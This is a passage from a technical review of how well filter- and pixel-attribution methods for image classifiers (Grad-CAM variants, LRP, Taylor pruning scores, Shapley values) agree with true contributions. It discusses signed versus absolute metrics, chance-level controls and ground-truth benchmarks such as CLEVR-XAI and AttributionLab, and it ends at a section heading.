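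Rectified comparison is defensible for methods meant to show only supporting evidence. Grad-CAM++, for example, gives filter 3 a coefficient of zero by design, so a signed comparison would mostly measure the effect of that choice. The result of a rectified comparison applies only to the supporting filters.

Reporting positive and negative parts separately is often better than choosing one comparison. Write s⁺ for the positive scores and s⁻ for the sizes of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, and likewise for c. The numerator of the signed cosine splits into four sums:

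s·c = s⁺·c⁺ + s⁻·c⁻ − s⁺·c⁻ − s⁻·c⁺

The first two sums measure agreement, and the last two measure the damage from wrong signs. For the explanation (3, 1, 4, 2), they are 14, 0, 16 and 0, which shows that the whole problem is opposing evidence presented as support. The totals also show how much evidence opposed a prediction, which the net value alone would hide. The toy logit of 2 consists of +6 and −4, whereas another image could reach the same logit with +2 and nothing against it.

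*TRACE* (2026) reports both positive and negative scores for models that answer yes-or-no questions about sound recordings, with the difference between the two answers' logits as the target. Positive scores dominated overall, whatever the correct answer. For questions about the order of events, however, the net score of the relevant event was +0.166 when the models correctly answered yes and −0.051 when they correctly answered no. It was −0.026 when they wrongly answered no and +0.112 when they wrongly answered yes. The sign therefore followed the models' answer, positive for yes and negative for no, whether or not the answer was correct, which absolute scores would not have shown.

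### Chance levels

Dropping signs also raises the agreement that unrelated scores reach by chance. Suppose that the scores and the contributions are independent and follow a normal distribution around zero. With signs, their cosine similarity is close to 0 if there are many filters; for 2,048 filters, its standard deviation is about 0.02. Without signs, every product in the numerator is positive, and the cosine approaches

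E|s| × E|c| / ( √E[s²] × √E[c²] ) = 2/π ≈ 0.64

because the average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π) and its root mean square is 1. If both lists are rectified instead, the limit is 1/π, or about 0.32. An absolute cosine of 0.64 could therefore mean that a method knows nothing about the filters.

The chance level depends on how the values are distributed. For example, it is 0.5 if the absolute values follow an exponential distribution. It can be much higher in very small layers. Shuffling the toy layer's contributions among its filters and comparing them with the original gives an average cosine of 0.03 with signs and 0.83 without. Even the worst arrangement, which gives the largest absolute value to the filter that originally had the smallest, and so on, has a cosine of 0.67 without signs.

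Every absolute or rectified cosine therefore needs a shuffled control. This means randomly reassigning the method's scores among the filters, recomputing the cosine, repeating this many times and reporting the average next to the actual result. Pearson and Spearman correlations both subtract the mean, so they average zero for independent lists even when the signs are removed. This makes them safer than cosine for comparing absolute values, but they can also be high if the two lists share a pattern unrelated to the explanation.

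A dispute about integrated gradients shows how large this effect can be. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, the Spearman correlation between the two explanations stayed high for absolute scores but fell to zero for signed scores almost as soon as the top layers were random.

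Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, examined the same test on a small digit classifier, using 50 images. They traced the high absolute correlation of nearly 1.0 to two causes. First, nearly 80 percent of the pixels are black, the same as the baseline, so integrated gradients gives them a score of exactly zero in any network. Without those pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Second, the formula multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by its brightness, which accounts for the remaining correlation. Random numbers multiplied by the same brightness values had an absolute correlation of 0.424. When the signs were kept, the correlation was 0.0 even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly add that this removes one argument against the explanations but does not make them trustworthy.

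Filter scores have the same two weaknesses. An inactive filter gets zero from any method that multiplies by activation, and an active filter's score contains the same activation as its true contribution. Suppose that 90 percent of the filters are inactive and that the scores of the others are unrelated to the truth. The absolute Spearman correlation is then

(1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³) / (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 0.996

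Zeros that both lists share do not affect cosine, so its chance level for normally distributed values stays at 0.64. Shuffling over all the filters would misalign the zeros and give a chance level of only 0.06, so the shuffle should include only the active filters. A stricter control shuffles only the effects per unit of activation and then multiplies them by the real activations. Agreement above the level of this control shows that the method has captured something about the weights, not just which filters were active.

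### Cancellation within a feature map

A single filter's contribution can also have both positive and negative parts. Suppose that filter A's activation at one position raises the logit by 5 and its activation at another lowers it by 4, while filter B's activation raises it by 3 at a single position. Summing over positions gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 3. Taking absolute values before summing gives A 9 and B 3, which reverses the ranking. Setting negative values to zero before summing gives A 5 and B 3.

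This cannot happen in a linear readout with a zero baseline, where every position in a map has the same weight and no activation is negative. It can happen in earlier layers, before nonlinear layers, or when the baseline is an average with some activations above it and others below.

If the effects at different positions add up, removing filter A lowers the logit by 1, so a filter's contribution should be calculated by summing the effects before taking any absolute value. Summing absolute values instead measures how much the filter does across the image, including effects that offset each other. Both quantities may be of interest, but they are easy to confuse because similar-looking formulas can differ on this point. The Taylor score takes the absolute value after summing over the map, whereas Ngorima and colleagues take it at every position first. The Taylor score would give filter A less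 than filter B, and their score would give it three times as much.

A safe approach is to compare the detailed signed values before summarizing them. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains language models, does this when checking whether repeated calculations agree. It compares the signed contributions of individual coordinates by cosine similarity, requiring a median of at least 0.99, before converting them into one magnitude per word fragment.

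Averaging over images can also cancel contributions. A filter that contributes +4 to half of the images and −4 to the rest has a mean of 0. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports the signed mean along with the fraction of examples that share the majority sign. For this filter the fraction would be 0.5, which indicates that the mean describes none of the images.

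In integrated gradients, contributions can also cancel along the path from the baseline. Cai and colleagues give the example (a₁ − a₂)² with both activations at 1. The two activations rise together, so the gradients stay at zero and both filters get a score of 0. Removing either filter would change the output from 0 to 1, so ablation gives each a score of −1. Cai and colleagues suggest averaging over several paths, but that would not help here. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the filters and also gives 0, because the first filter added raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. Any method that treats the two filters alike and satisfies completeness has to give them both 0.

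More cancellation can make an explanation better on some measures and worse on others. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares two versions of a pixel method that weights the steps along the path. One version restores the sign of each pixel's gradient at every step, so that opposite influences cancel. It did worse in every fidelity test, by factors of up to 2.1, but better on two measures of how well the map located the object.

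### Backward rules that keep only positive relevance

Some methods discard negative values while they compute the scores, so no later choice of metric can bring them back. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that this can do more damage than losing the opposing evidence. They studied methods that pass relevance backwards through a network, as LRP does. One common rule, which appears under several names, including LRP-α1β0, counts only positive influences:

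relevance of input i = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ ) × relevance of unit j

This is the basic LRP rule with all negative products of activation and weight set to zero. In the toy layer, it divides the logit of 2 among filters 1, 2 and 4 in the ratio 3:1:2, which gives scores of (1, 0.33, 0, 0.67). These scores have a rectified cosine of 1 and a signed cosine of 0.68 with the true contributions.

In a deep network, the rule applies once per layer. Each application multiplies the list of relevance values by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass multiplies it by a product of such matrices. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions this product approaches a matrix of rank one as the number of layers grows. A rank-one matrix turns every list into a multiple of the same fixed list, so the relevance arriving from later layers can change only the overall size or sign of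 the resulting pattern.

An example with two units per layer shows this. Suppose that at every layer, the first unit passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first input and 0.3 to the second, while the second unit passes on 0.4 and 0.6. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the inputs hold (0.7, 0.3) after one layer, (0.61, 0.39) after two and (0.572, 0.428) after five. If it all starts at the second, they hold (0.4, 0.6), (0.52, 0.48) and (0.570, 0.430). After five layers, the result barely depends on the starting unit, which might be the difference between explaining "wolf" and explaining "dog". Negative values can prevent this. If one unit passes on 1.5 and −0.5 and the other −0.5 and 1.5, the totals are still preserved, but the difference between the two results doubles with each layer.

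The theorem describes an infinite series of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how strong the effect is in real networks. They tested VGG-16, a 50-layer residual network and a small six-layer network on 200 images. In the most direct test, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with two lists of random numbers, passed both backwards and measured the cosine similarity of the results. All but two of the methods with modified backward rules, DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, reached at least 0.99, though one strongly signed variant of LRP converged less on VGG-16. Even in the small network, the median similarity for LRP-α1β0 was within a millionth of 1.

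Two other tests gave similar results. Sixt and colleagues compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random class, using an image similarity measure that is 1 for identical pictures. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In the second test, similar to that of Adebayo and colleagues, they replaced the weights of the later layers with random ones, and the heatmaps of the affected methods stayed nearly the same. An explanation that barely changes with the class or the later layers cannot account for the network's choice. Sixt and colleagues think few people noticed the problem because popular test images show only one class of object and there is no ground truth to check the heatmaps against.

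Keeping some negative relevance does not always prevent convergence. LRP-α2β1 subtracts negative influences but gives more weight to positive ones, and it still converged. DeepLIFT did not converge, because negative weights let its positive and negative relevance feed into each other. When Sixt and colleagues passed the two parts back separately, DeepLIFT converged as well. This strongly supports their explanation of the convergence, at least for the rules that multiply non-negative matrices. Guided backpropagation, which applies ReLU to the gradients, fails in a different way. For PatternAttribution, they have measurements but no proof.

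One common remedy uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive influences in the convolutional ones. With this remedy, changing the later layers of VGG-16 altered the brightness of whole regions in the heatmaps, but not the details within them. The remedy did not solve the problem on the residual network.

How much filter scores suffer from dropping negative contributions depends on the layer. In the last convolutional layer of a network with a linear readout, only one matrix lies between the filters and the logit, so positive-only scores still depend on the class weights and mainly lose the negative contributions. Many layers earlier, the same rule could give the filters nearly the same scores for "wolf" as for "dog". A quick way to check for this is to compute the scores for two classes and compare them with their signs kept.

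## How closely do the methods agree with the truth in trained networks?

When nonlinear layers follow the filters, researchers must choose a definition of the true contribution and then measure it. Most such measurements date from 2016 to 2021. The best scores agreed closely with the measured contributions, but results varied widely between networks and layers, and some low results came from comparing quantities in different units.

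### Heatmap coefficients and Shapley values

Jung and Oh (2021) made the most direct comparison. Their ground truth was the Shapley values of the 512 feature maps at the end of VGG16, which they estimated by switching on the maps in 10,000 random orders. This takes about five million runs of the later layers for each image. They computed the cosine similarity between these values and the coefficients of six methods, using 500 images from each of three collections (ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and COCO) and a separate network trained on each collection.

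The last column of the table comes from a heatmap test on 1,000 VOC images. It shows the average percentage drop in the network's confidence when the network is given only the highlighted region, so lower is better.

| Method | Cosine, ImageNet | Cosine, VOC | Cosine, COCO | Average drop, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 17.15 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 | 25.49 |
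| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 | 30.73 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.327 | 0.350 | 30.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.412 | 17.20 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 | 17.49 |

VGG16 is a better test than a residual network with a linear readout, because several fully connected layers follow its last convolution. With a linear readout, LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM would both get a cosine of 1 on any image with a positive logit. The high cosines in VGG16 suggest that the filters interact only mildly in the fully connected layers, at least on ImageNet.

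The heatmaps that Jung and Oh drew from the Shapley estimates suggest that the filters interact more in the VOC network, where LIFT-CAM's cosine is also lower, than in the ImageNet network. If filters did not interact, a single ordering of the filters would give the exact values, and more orderings would not help. On ImageNet, going from one ordering to 100 barely changed the share of images in which the highlighted region alone raised the network's confidence (25.9 to 26.4 percent). On VOC, that share rose from 37.4 to 43.6 percent.

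Jung and Oh attribute Ablation-CAM's slightly lower cosines to its lack of completeness, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because cosine does not measure the total. In the toy layer, Ablation-CAM's scores add up to 1 instead of 2 and still have a cosine of 1. The cosine drops only if interactions change some filters' scores by a larger factor than others. Negative logits, which reverse all of Ablation-CAM's signs, could also lower the cosine. If they occurred in 1.6 percent of the VOC images, they would account for the whole gap between 0.918 and 0.888.

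Score-CAM's cosine of 0.195 may contain no information about individual filters. Giving every filter in the toy layer the same score produces a cosine of 0.18, because the contributions add up to a positive number. The comparison needs a shuffled control to show whether Score-CAM does better than uniform scores.

Yet Score-CAM's heatmaps did much better than Ablation-CAM's on the VOC test, and Grad-CAM++'s nearly matched LIFT-CAM's, so methods with low cosine similarities could still produce good heatmaps.

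### How much of Grad-CAM's gap is a difference in units?

Grad-CAM's coefficient is an effect per unit of activation, while a Shapley value is a whole contribution. Even perfect gradients would therefore get a cosine below 1. In a linear readout, the cosine between the weights and the contributions is

cosine = Σₖ wₖ²aₖ / ( √Σₖ wₖ² × √Σₖ wₖ²aₖ² )

If weights and activations are unrelated and there are many filters, this is approximately the mean activation divided by the root mean square activation. If half of the filters are inactive and the activations of the rest follow an exponential distribution, the result is 0.5, even though every gradient is exactly right. The result is 0.63 with 20 percent of the filters inactive and 0.32 with 80 percent inactive. Grad-CAM's measured 0.489 is within this range, so the difference in units alone could explain a gap this large.

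VGG16 is not a linear readout, so this calculation shows only what is possible. A fairer test would multiply each gradient by its activation and sum over the map. Jung and Oh's table does not include this quantity, but it would probably score much higher than Grad-CAM. Removing one of 512 filters is usually a small change, so gradient times activation, which is a linear estimate of the effect of removal, should be close to the measured effect. Ablation-CAM uses the measured effects, which had a cosine similarity of 0.972 with the true contributions.

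Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives a theoretical reason to expect the same. Cai replaces the network's response with a linear approximation around the actual activations. Adding a player to any group then changes the output by the player's gradient times its activation, so this product is its Shapley value. The players in Cai's paper are image positions, but the argument also applies to filters.

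Grad-CAM also has a real fault in this network. Max pooling follows the last convolution of VGG16 and keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so the other positions have a gradient of zero. Grad-CAM averages these zeros with the rest. Multiplying XGrad-CAM's coefficient by the total activation avoids this fault, but this advantage cannot be seen in the two raw cosines, 0.489 and 0.406.

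No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison filter by filter. Cai tested new methods on 12 networks but used heatmap measures.

### Pruning scores and the oracle

Pruning research offers many more measurements. It judges methods against an oracle, which is the change in loss measured when each filter is removed in turn. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues measured this for all 4,224 convolutional feature maps of a VGG-16 network they had fine-tuned to recognize 200 species of birds. They measured each filter's effect on the average loss over the training images, not its contribution to the logit of one image.

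The Taylor score had an average Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the oracle, calculated within each of the 13 convolutional layers and then averaged. Other scores that are also quick to compute had lower averages. Optimal brain damage, an older method that uses second derivatives of the loss, had 0.59, average activation 0.56, and weight size 0.27. The Taylor score did best in the first layer (0.95) and worst in the eighth (0.54). In the last layer, which most heatmap methods use, the Taylor score and average activation both had a correlation of 0.77.

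The Taylor score also beat weight size in three other fine-tuned networks, where its average correlation was between 0.60 and 0.81, compared with 0.17 to 0.36 for weight size. But in AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the two were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.57. Weight size may do badly after fine-tuning because the weights still largely reflect the earlier training on other images.

When Molchanov and colleagues ranked filters from all layers of the bird network together, the Taylor score's correlation fell to 0.14. The raw scores have different scales in different layers. Dividing each layer's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares raised the correlation to 0.73.

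### Signed and absolute oracles

Molchanov and colleagues tried two versions of the oracle, where C is the loss:

signed oracleₖ = C(without filter k) − C(with all filters)

absolute oracleₖ = | C(without filter k) − C(with all filters) |

Pruning starts with the filters that have the lowest values. Under the signed oracle, these are the filters whose removal lowers the loss most, and under the absolute oracle, they are the ones whose removal changes it least. When the researchers removed filters in each order without retraining, the absolute oracle kept accuracy higher. This surprised them because the signed oracle removes harmful filters first. They concluded that many individually helpful removals add up to large changes that make the network unstable.

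For example, suppose that the loss is the square of an error, the error is 3, and two filters each add 3 to it. Removing either filter lowers the loss from 9 to 0, so the signed oracle gives each a value of −9 and removes both early. But removing both changes the error to −3 and returns the loss to 9, because each filter looked harmful only when the other was present. The absolute oracle gives both filters a value of 9 and removes them late.

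The individual improvements in the bird network were tiny. Its training loss started at 0.00461, and this kind of loss cannot be negative, so removing one filter could lower it by at most 0.00461. The damage must have built up over many removals.

All the correlations above use the absolute oracle. A correlation of 0.73 therefore indicates that the Taylor score identifies influential filters, but not that it distinguishes helpful filters from harmful ones.

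The two quantities also take the absolute value at different stages. The oracle averages the loss over images first, while the Taylor score takes the absolute value for each image and then averages. Opposite effects on different images therefore cancel in the oracle but not in the Taylor score, so some of the disagreement may come from the averaging rather than bad gradients.

### Newer networks

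Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison on larger networks trained on ImageNet in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. Their oracle is the squared change in loss, which ranks filters in the same order as the absolute change. To compute their new score, they multiply each feature map by a gate fixed at 1 and square the gradient of the loss with respect to that gate. The gate's gradient equals each activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, summed over the map, so the score is close to the Taylor score of 2016. The main change is that the gate comes after batch normalization.

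The table gives Spearman correlations with the oracle, first within layers (averaged) and then across all layers.

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate after batch normalization | 0.870 / 0.965 | 0.974 / 0.999 | 0.849 / 0.932 |
| Taylor score of 2016 | 0.586 / 0.287 | 0.581 / 0.968 | 0.699 / 0.472 |
| Weight size | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.603 / 0.812 | 0.737 / 0.300 |

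The 2016 Taylor score did slightly worse than weight size within layers on all three networks. The paper's headline correlation of above 93 percent is for all layers together. The figures of 0.85 to 0.97 are more relevant for ranking filters within one layer. On VGG11-BN, the 2016 Taylor score reached 0.968 across layers but only 0.581 within them, so it mostly identified which layers mattered.

Batch normalization probably explains much of the old score's failure. In a smaller residual network, ResNet-18, moving the gate from after the normalization to before it lowered the correlation from 0.955 to 0.275 for the first convolution of each block. During training, batch normalization divides each map by its own spread over a batch of images. Making the whole map 1 percent stronger beforehand therefore barely changes the output, so the gate's gradient is near zero however important the filter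 is. The effects on individual images cancel over the batch. Molchanov and colleagues prevented this cancellation by squaring the gradients for each image separately, and the correlation recovered to 0.642.

With the gate in the better position, squaring for each image usually lowered the correlation within layers. It fell from 0.870 to 0.817 on ResNet-101 and from 0.974 to 0.800 on VGG11-BN, but rose from 0.849 to 0.898 on DenseNet-201. This fits the concern about averaging, since the oracle also averages over images before discarding the sign.

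Signs also caused trouble in the ResNet-18 experiment. Optimal brain damage had a correlation of 0.901 with the oracle over all layers, yet it pruned the network badly. Molchanov and colleagues computed the correlation from squared scores but pruned with the signed scores, as the original method prescribes, so they removed filters with large negative scores first.

### Does agreement fall as training proceeds?

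In *RePr*, Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018) tested the Taylor score on small image classifiers, such as one with three layers of 32 filters. Their oracle was the drop in accuracy after zeroing a filter. Early in training, the score's correlation with this oracle was similar to the 0.73 reported in 2016, but it fell considerably as the networks converged. They explain that a filter that has finished learning has a low gradient, whether or not the network's accuracy depends on it.

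This happens because the loss is nearly flat when the network is confident. Suppose the logit of the true class is 7 higher than that of its only rival, so the loss is about 0.0009, and one filter adds 8 to this lead. The gradient predicts that removing the filter will raise the loss by about 0.007. In fact, the lead becomes −1, the network picks the wrong class, and the loss rises by 1.3.

But convergence cannot be the only cause. The 2016 bird network had already reached a training loss of 0.00461 when its Taylor score correlated at 0.73, and the gate score did well on fully trained networks in 2019. Prakash and colleagues also compared a score based on the loss with an oracle based on accuracy, which changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong. Explanations of the logit avoid the convergence problem, since the logit's gradient does not vanish just because the network is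 confident.

In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) deleted individual weights, one at a time, rather than whole filters. They compared the 10 percent of weights whose deletion most affected accuracy with the 10 percent largest in size. The two groups overlapped by at most about 25 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Deleting one weight rarely changes many predictions, so many weights probably tie in their effect on accuracy, and ordering those ties arbitrarily lowers the overlap. The result agrees with the low correlations for weight size in 2016, but provides little evidence about filters.

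### A network trained to explain another

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, trained a second network, the explainer, to estimate contributions. The networks to be explained recognized animals, and a special training method had made each filter in their top layer respond to one part of the animal, such as the eyes. For every image, the explainer produces a weight αₖ for each filter and approximates the classifier's score:

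score ≈ b + Σₖ αₖyₖ

Here yₖ is the filter's total activation, so αₖyₖ is its estimated contribution.

When the explainer was trained only to reproduce the score, many sets of weights could give the same total, and the set it learned attributed the score to very few filters. Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls the weights towards the classifier's gradients early in training and then fades.

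To check the result, they removed all activations of the filters for one part p and measured the drop in the score, Δₚ. They rescaled these drops so that they add up to the classifier's score y, and compared them with sₚ, the summed contributions that the explainer gave to the part's filters:

cₚ = y × Δₚ / Σ Δ

error = average of |sₚ − cₚ| / average of y

They computed these errors for dogs only.

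| Training | Eye | Mouth and nose | Ear | Torso | Leg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.399 | 0.267 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.084 | 0.164 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.181 | 0.153 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.089 |

If the five parts cover the whole score, an explainer that credits every part with zero has an average error of at least 0.2. The explainer trained only on the score did little better than that, while the one trained with the penalty had an average error of 0.089. Its five errors still add up to 0.443. Misplaced credit counts twice, once for the part that should have received it and once for the part that did, so this explainer gave roughly 22 percent of the score to the wrong parts. The low errors for ears and torso may only mean that these parts contributed little.

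Reproducing the classifier's decisions did not guarantee correct contributions. Averaged over the six animals, the accuracy of the two explainers differed by at most 1.1 percentage points on each of the four network types, but one explainer's contributions had almost twice the error of the other's.

The test does not cover negative contributions, because Chen and colleagues set negative gradients to zero and allowed the explainer only positive weights. Rescaling also hides some interactions. If two parts can each fully replace the other, removing either one changes nothing, so the formula gives both zero credit or, if there are no other parts, divides by zero.

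No later study appears to have repeated this test on filters, but a recent one shows that learned importance can be badly wrong. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026) trained networks on simulated brain recordings with a learned gate for each of seven input features. The gates' ranking of the features was consistent across training runs, but it correlated negatively with the effects of removing the features. The feature whose removal did the most harm had the lowest gate importance.

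### Is the comparison circular?

The best methods were usually those closest to the chosen definition of the truth. LIFT-CAM approximates Shapley values, and Jung and Oh tested it against them. The Taylor and gate scores approximate the change in loss after removal, which the oracle measures. If Jung and Oh had used ablation as the truth instead, Ablation-CAM would have had a cosine similarity of 1 on every image with a positive logit, and LIFT-CAM would have come second. Sarpong and Commey write that no ground-truth attribution exists, which is fair for a network like VGG16 but not for a linear readout.

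The choice of definition affects the order of the top two methods much more than the large gaps below them. On ImageNet, ablation and Shapley values have a cosine of 0.972, or an angle of about 14 degrees, while Grad-CAM and Shapley values have a cosine of 0.489, or about 61 degrees. If these averages describe a typical image, Grad-CAM would be between 47 and 74 degrees from the ablation values, a cosine of 0.27 to 0.68. Its raw coefficients would therefore match poorly under either definition.

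A good reply to the objection is that these experiments test a shortcut. LIFT-CAM replaces millions of runs with a single backward pass and one extra run. A gradient score uses one backward pass per batch to estimate what the oracle finds by removing thousands of filters in turn. A score designed as an approximation can still be a poor one, as the Taylor score's 0.287 on ResNet-101 shows. The reply does not apply to Ablation-CAM when the truth is also defined by ablation, because the method and the truth are then the same calculation.

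Even if a method accurately estimates a quantity that takes a lot of computation to measure directly, that quantity may not be the right one to estimate, and direct interventions can give conflicting results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares deleting part of a network's weights with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from another input. It argues that the two measure different quantities, which diverge when several components carry the same information. Deleting a component may then have no effect even though the network uses it, and patching it may have an effect even though the network could do without it.

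*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports scores that agreed with each other but not with the effects of an intervention. For a linear model, Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times activation were identical. When the experimenters directly changed the 116 scored features inside the network, the correlation between the scores and the size of the effects was only 0.256. The correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.054, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

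## What do tests on networks with known mechanisms show?

Filters in trained networks rarely have an undisputed true contribution, and estimating one can take millions of runs. Some researchers avoid these problems by designing the images or the network so that they know in advance what can affect the output. Nearly all of these tests score pixels or image regions rather than filters. But anyone who knows all of a network's weights can choose a definition of contribution and calculate what its filters contribute.

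### Designed images

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface, and a typical question asks for the material of the tiny cyan sphere. Only one object holds the answer to such a question, so the ground truth is the set of pixels that show this object. The main score is the share of an explanation that falls on them:

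mass accuracy = (sum of scores on the target object) / (sum of all scores)

All scores are non-negative at this stage, so the test says nothing about signs.

There are good reasons to trust this ground truth. The background is the same in every image and carries no information about the answer. Objects vary in position and often overlap, and a new question can change the target without changing the image. The images are also unaltered, unlike those in tests that hide pixels. As a check, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which is visible only on the object itself. LRP averaged 0.87 on these questions and 0.85 on all simple questions, while integrated gradients averaged 0.70 and 0.71. Arras and colleagues concede that their masks leave out shadows, which could help a network recognize a shape.

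The network answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly, but this does not show that it used only the target object. Integrated gradients put 71 percent of its total attribution on the target and 97 percent on all objects together, so about a quarter fell on other objects. Integrated gradients may have been wrong, or the network may have compared the target with its neighbours, which is plausible because its architecture processes pairs of image positions. The designed images are not enough to tell which is true. Arras and colleagues also chose each method's settings by how well it scored on the same masks, which favours explanations that fit their assumption.

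Grad-CAM came last, with 9 percent of its total attribution on the target. The share was 29 percent for objects larger than 1,000 pixels, so its coarse heatmaps probably explain part of the poor result.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, use a dataset of two images, one per class, to show how designed images can mislead. One image contains a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left, and the other contains a round object in the centre and another at the lower right. Both objects in each image count as relevant by design. The trained network classified both images correctly. It still did so when shown only the objects near the edge, but its accuracy was 50 percent, or chance level, when shown only the central ones. An explanation that highlighted only the edge objects would therefore be correct for this network, even though it would not match the designed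 ground truth.

With two test images, 50 percent means one correct answer, so this is weak evidence about how often networks ignore intended features. It does show that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using them.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, make the same objection to CLEVR-XAI. They propose keeping a trained network fixed and adjusting the pixels of small patches until the network responds in a planned way. Patch A raises the output F for some class. They optimize patch B to activate another class while leaving F unchanged, both alone and next to A, by adding the penalty

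[F(A and B) − F(A)]² + [F(B) − F(neither)]²

If both terms reach zero, an explanation of F should give patch B no credit. The same technique can create two patches that are each enough on their own to produce the full output, which is a case of saturation in a real trained network. Zhang and colleagues object that such patches don't resemble the training images and that it is still unclear which parts of a patch contribute.

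### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues instead set all the weights themselves. In their main test, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). About half of the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the patch's colour, and the rest have the background colour. The network has to name the colour with the most pixels.

Its first layers detect colours. For whole numbers x, ReLU units can test whether x is greater than i:

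G(x, i) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

This gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Two such tests identify a single number n:

I(x, n) = ReLU( G(x, n − 1) − G(x, n) )

To detect the colour (R, G, B) at a pixel with values (r, g, b), the network combines three of these units:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU( I(r, R) + I(g, G) + I(b, B) − 2 )

A detector for orange, (255, 127, 0), outputs 3 − 2 = 1 for an orange pixel, which matches on all three values. It outputs 0 for a (255, 127, 5) pixel, which matches on only two. Each target colour has its own channel, which is 1 wherever that colour appears and 0 everywhere else.

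Further convolutional layers add up each channel. The fully connected layers at the end only copy the totals, and are included so that the architecture resembles an ordinary classifier. Each colour's logit is therefore its pixel count. An extra blue pixel raises the blue logit by 1 and leaves the orange logit unchanged, so softmax gives orange a lower probability. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues assign a true value of 1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of the other colours and 0 to the background.

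They compare explanations with these values by precision and recall, adapted to continuous scores. With sⱼ for the score of pixel j and gⱼ for its true value, the formulas are

precision = Σⱼ |sⱼgⱼ| / Σⱼ |sⱼ|

recall = Σⱼ |sⱼgⱼ| / Σⱼ |gⱼ|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when an explanation highlights irrelevant pixels, and recall falls when it gives relevant ones low scores. Before the comparison, Zhang and colleagues divide the positive scores by the largest positive score and the negative scores by the size of the largest negative one. This removes information about how strong the support is relative to the opposition.

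Suppose four pixels have true values (1, 1, −1, 0) and an explanation gives them (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5). Precision and recall are both 2.5/3, so F1 is 0.83, even though the explanation gives the third pixel the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compare positive scores with positive pixels only, and negative scores with negative pixels only. In this example, F1 falls to 0.6 for the positive comparison, and recall is 0 for the negative one.

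The threshold for passing is an F1 of 0.5. Failing on one network is enough to refute the claim that a method works on every network of that kind, but passing on one proves very little.

### The same network as a test of filters

The colour channels used by Zhang and colleagues would make a convenient test, although their paper does not score filters. Suppose an image has 300 orange pixels, 200 blue, 150 green and 100 white. The orange logit is a linear readout, the sum of the orange channel, so the four channels contribute 300, 0, 0 and 0 to it. Ablation, the Shapley value and integrated gradients all give these values.

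The definitions give different contributions for the choice of orange over its rivals. The log-odds of orange are almost exactly its count minus the largest rival count, here 300 − 200 = 100. With empty channels as the baseline, the contributions are approximately as follows.

| Definition | Orange | Blue | Green | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 300 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 300 | −108 | −58 | −33 |
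| Integrated gradients | 300 | −197 | −2 | 0 |
| Pixel values of Zhang and colleagues, added up | 300 | −200 | −150 | −100 |

Removing the blue channel makes green the strongest competing channel and raises the log-odds only to 150, so ablation assigns blue a contribution of −50. When a network's output depends on a maximum, knowing every weight is not enough to determine how to divide that output. The values for opposing pixels have the correct sign, but making them all equal to −1 is a convention about their size.

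The probability itself is even less suitable. With a lead of 100 pixels, it rounds to 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic and stays at 1 if any single pixel disappears. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless applied DeepSHAP and integrated gradients to the softmax output.

The network also contains extra channels that respond only to colours the network was not designed for. These channels are inactive in normal images, so they contribute nothing. However, their connections to the counting layers are random and generally give them a nonzero gradient, so Grad-CAM's raw coefficients would wrongly assign importance to them. Multiplying by the activation would correct this. But a layer like this would be an unusually simple test, because it has few channels and each colour channel serves a single class.

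### Which methods passed?

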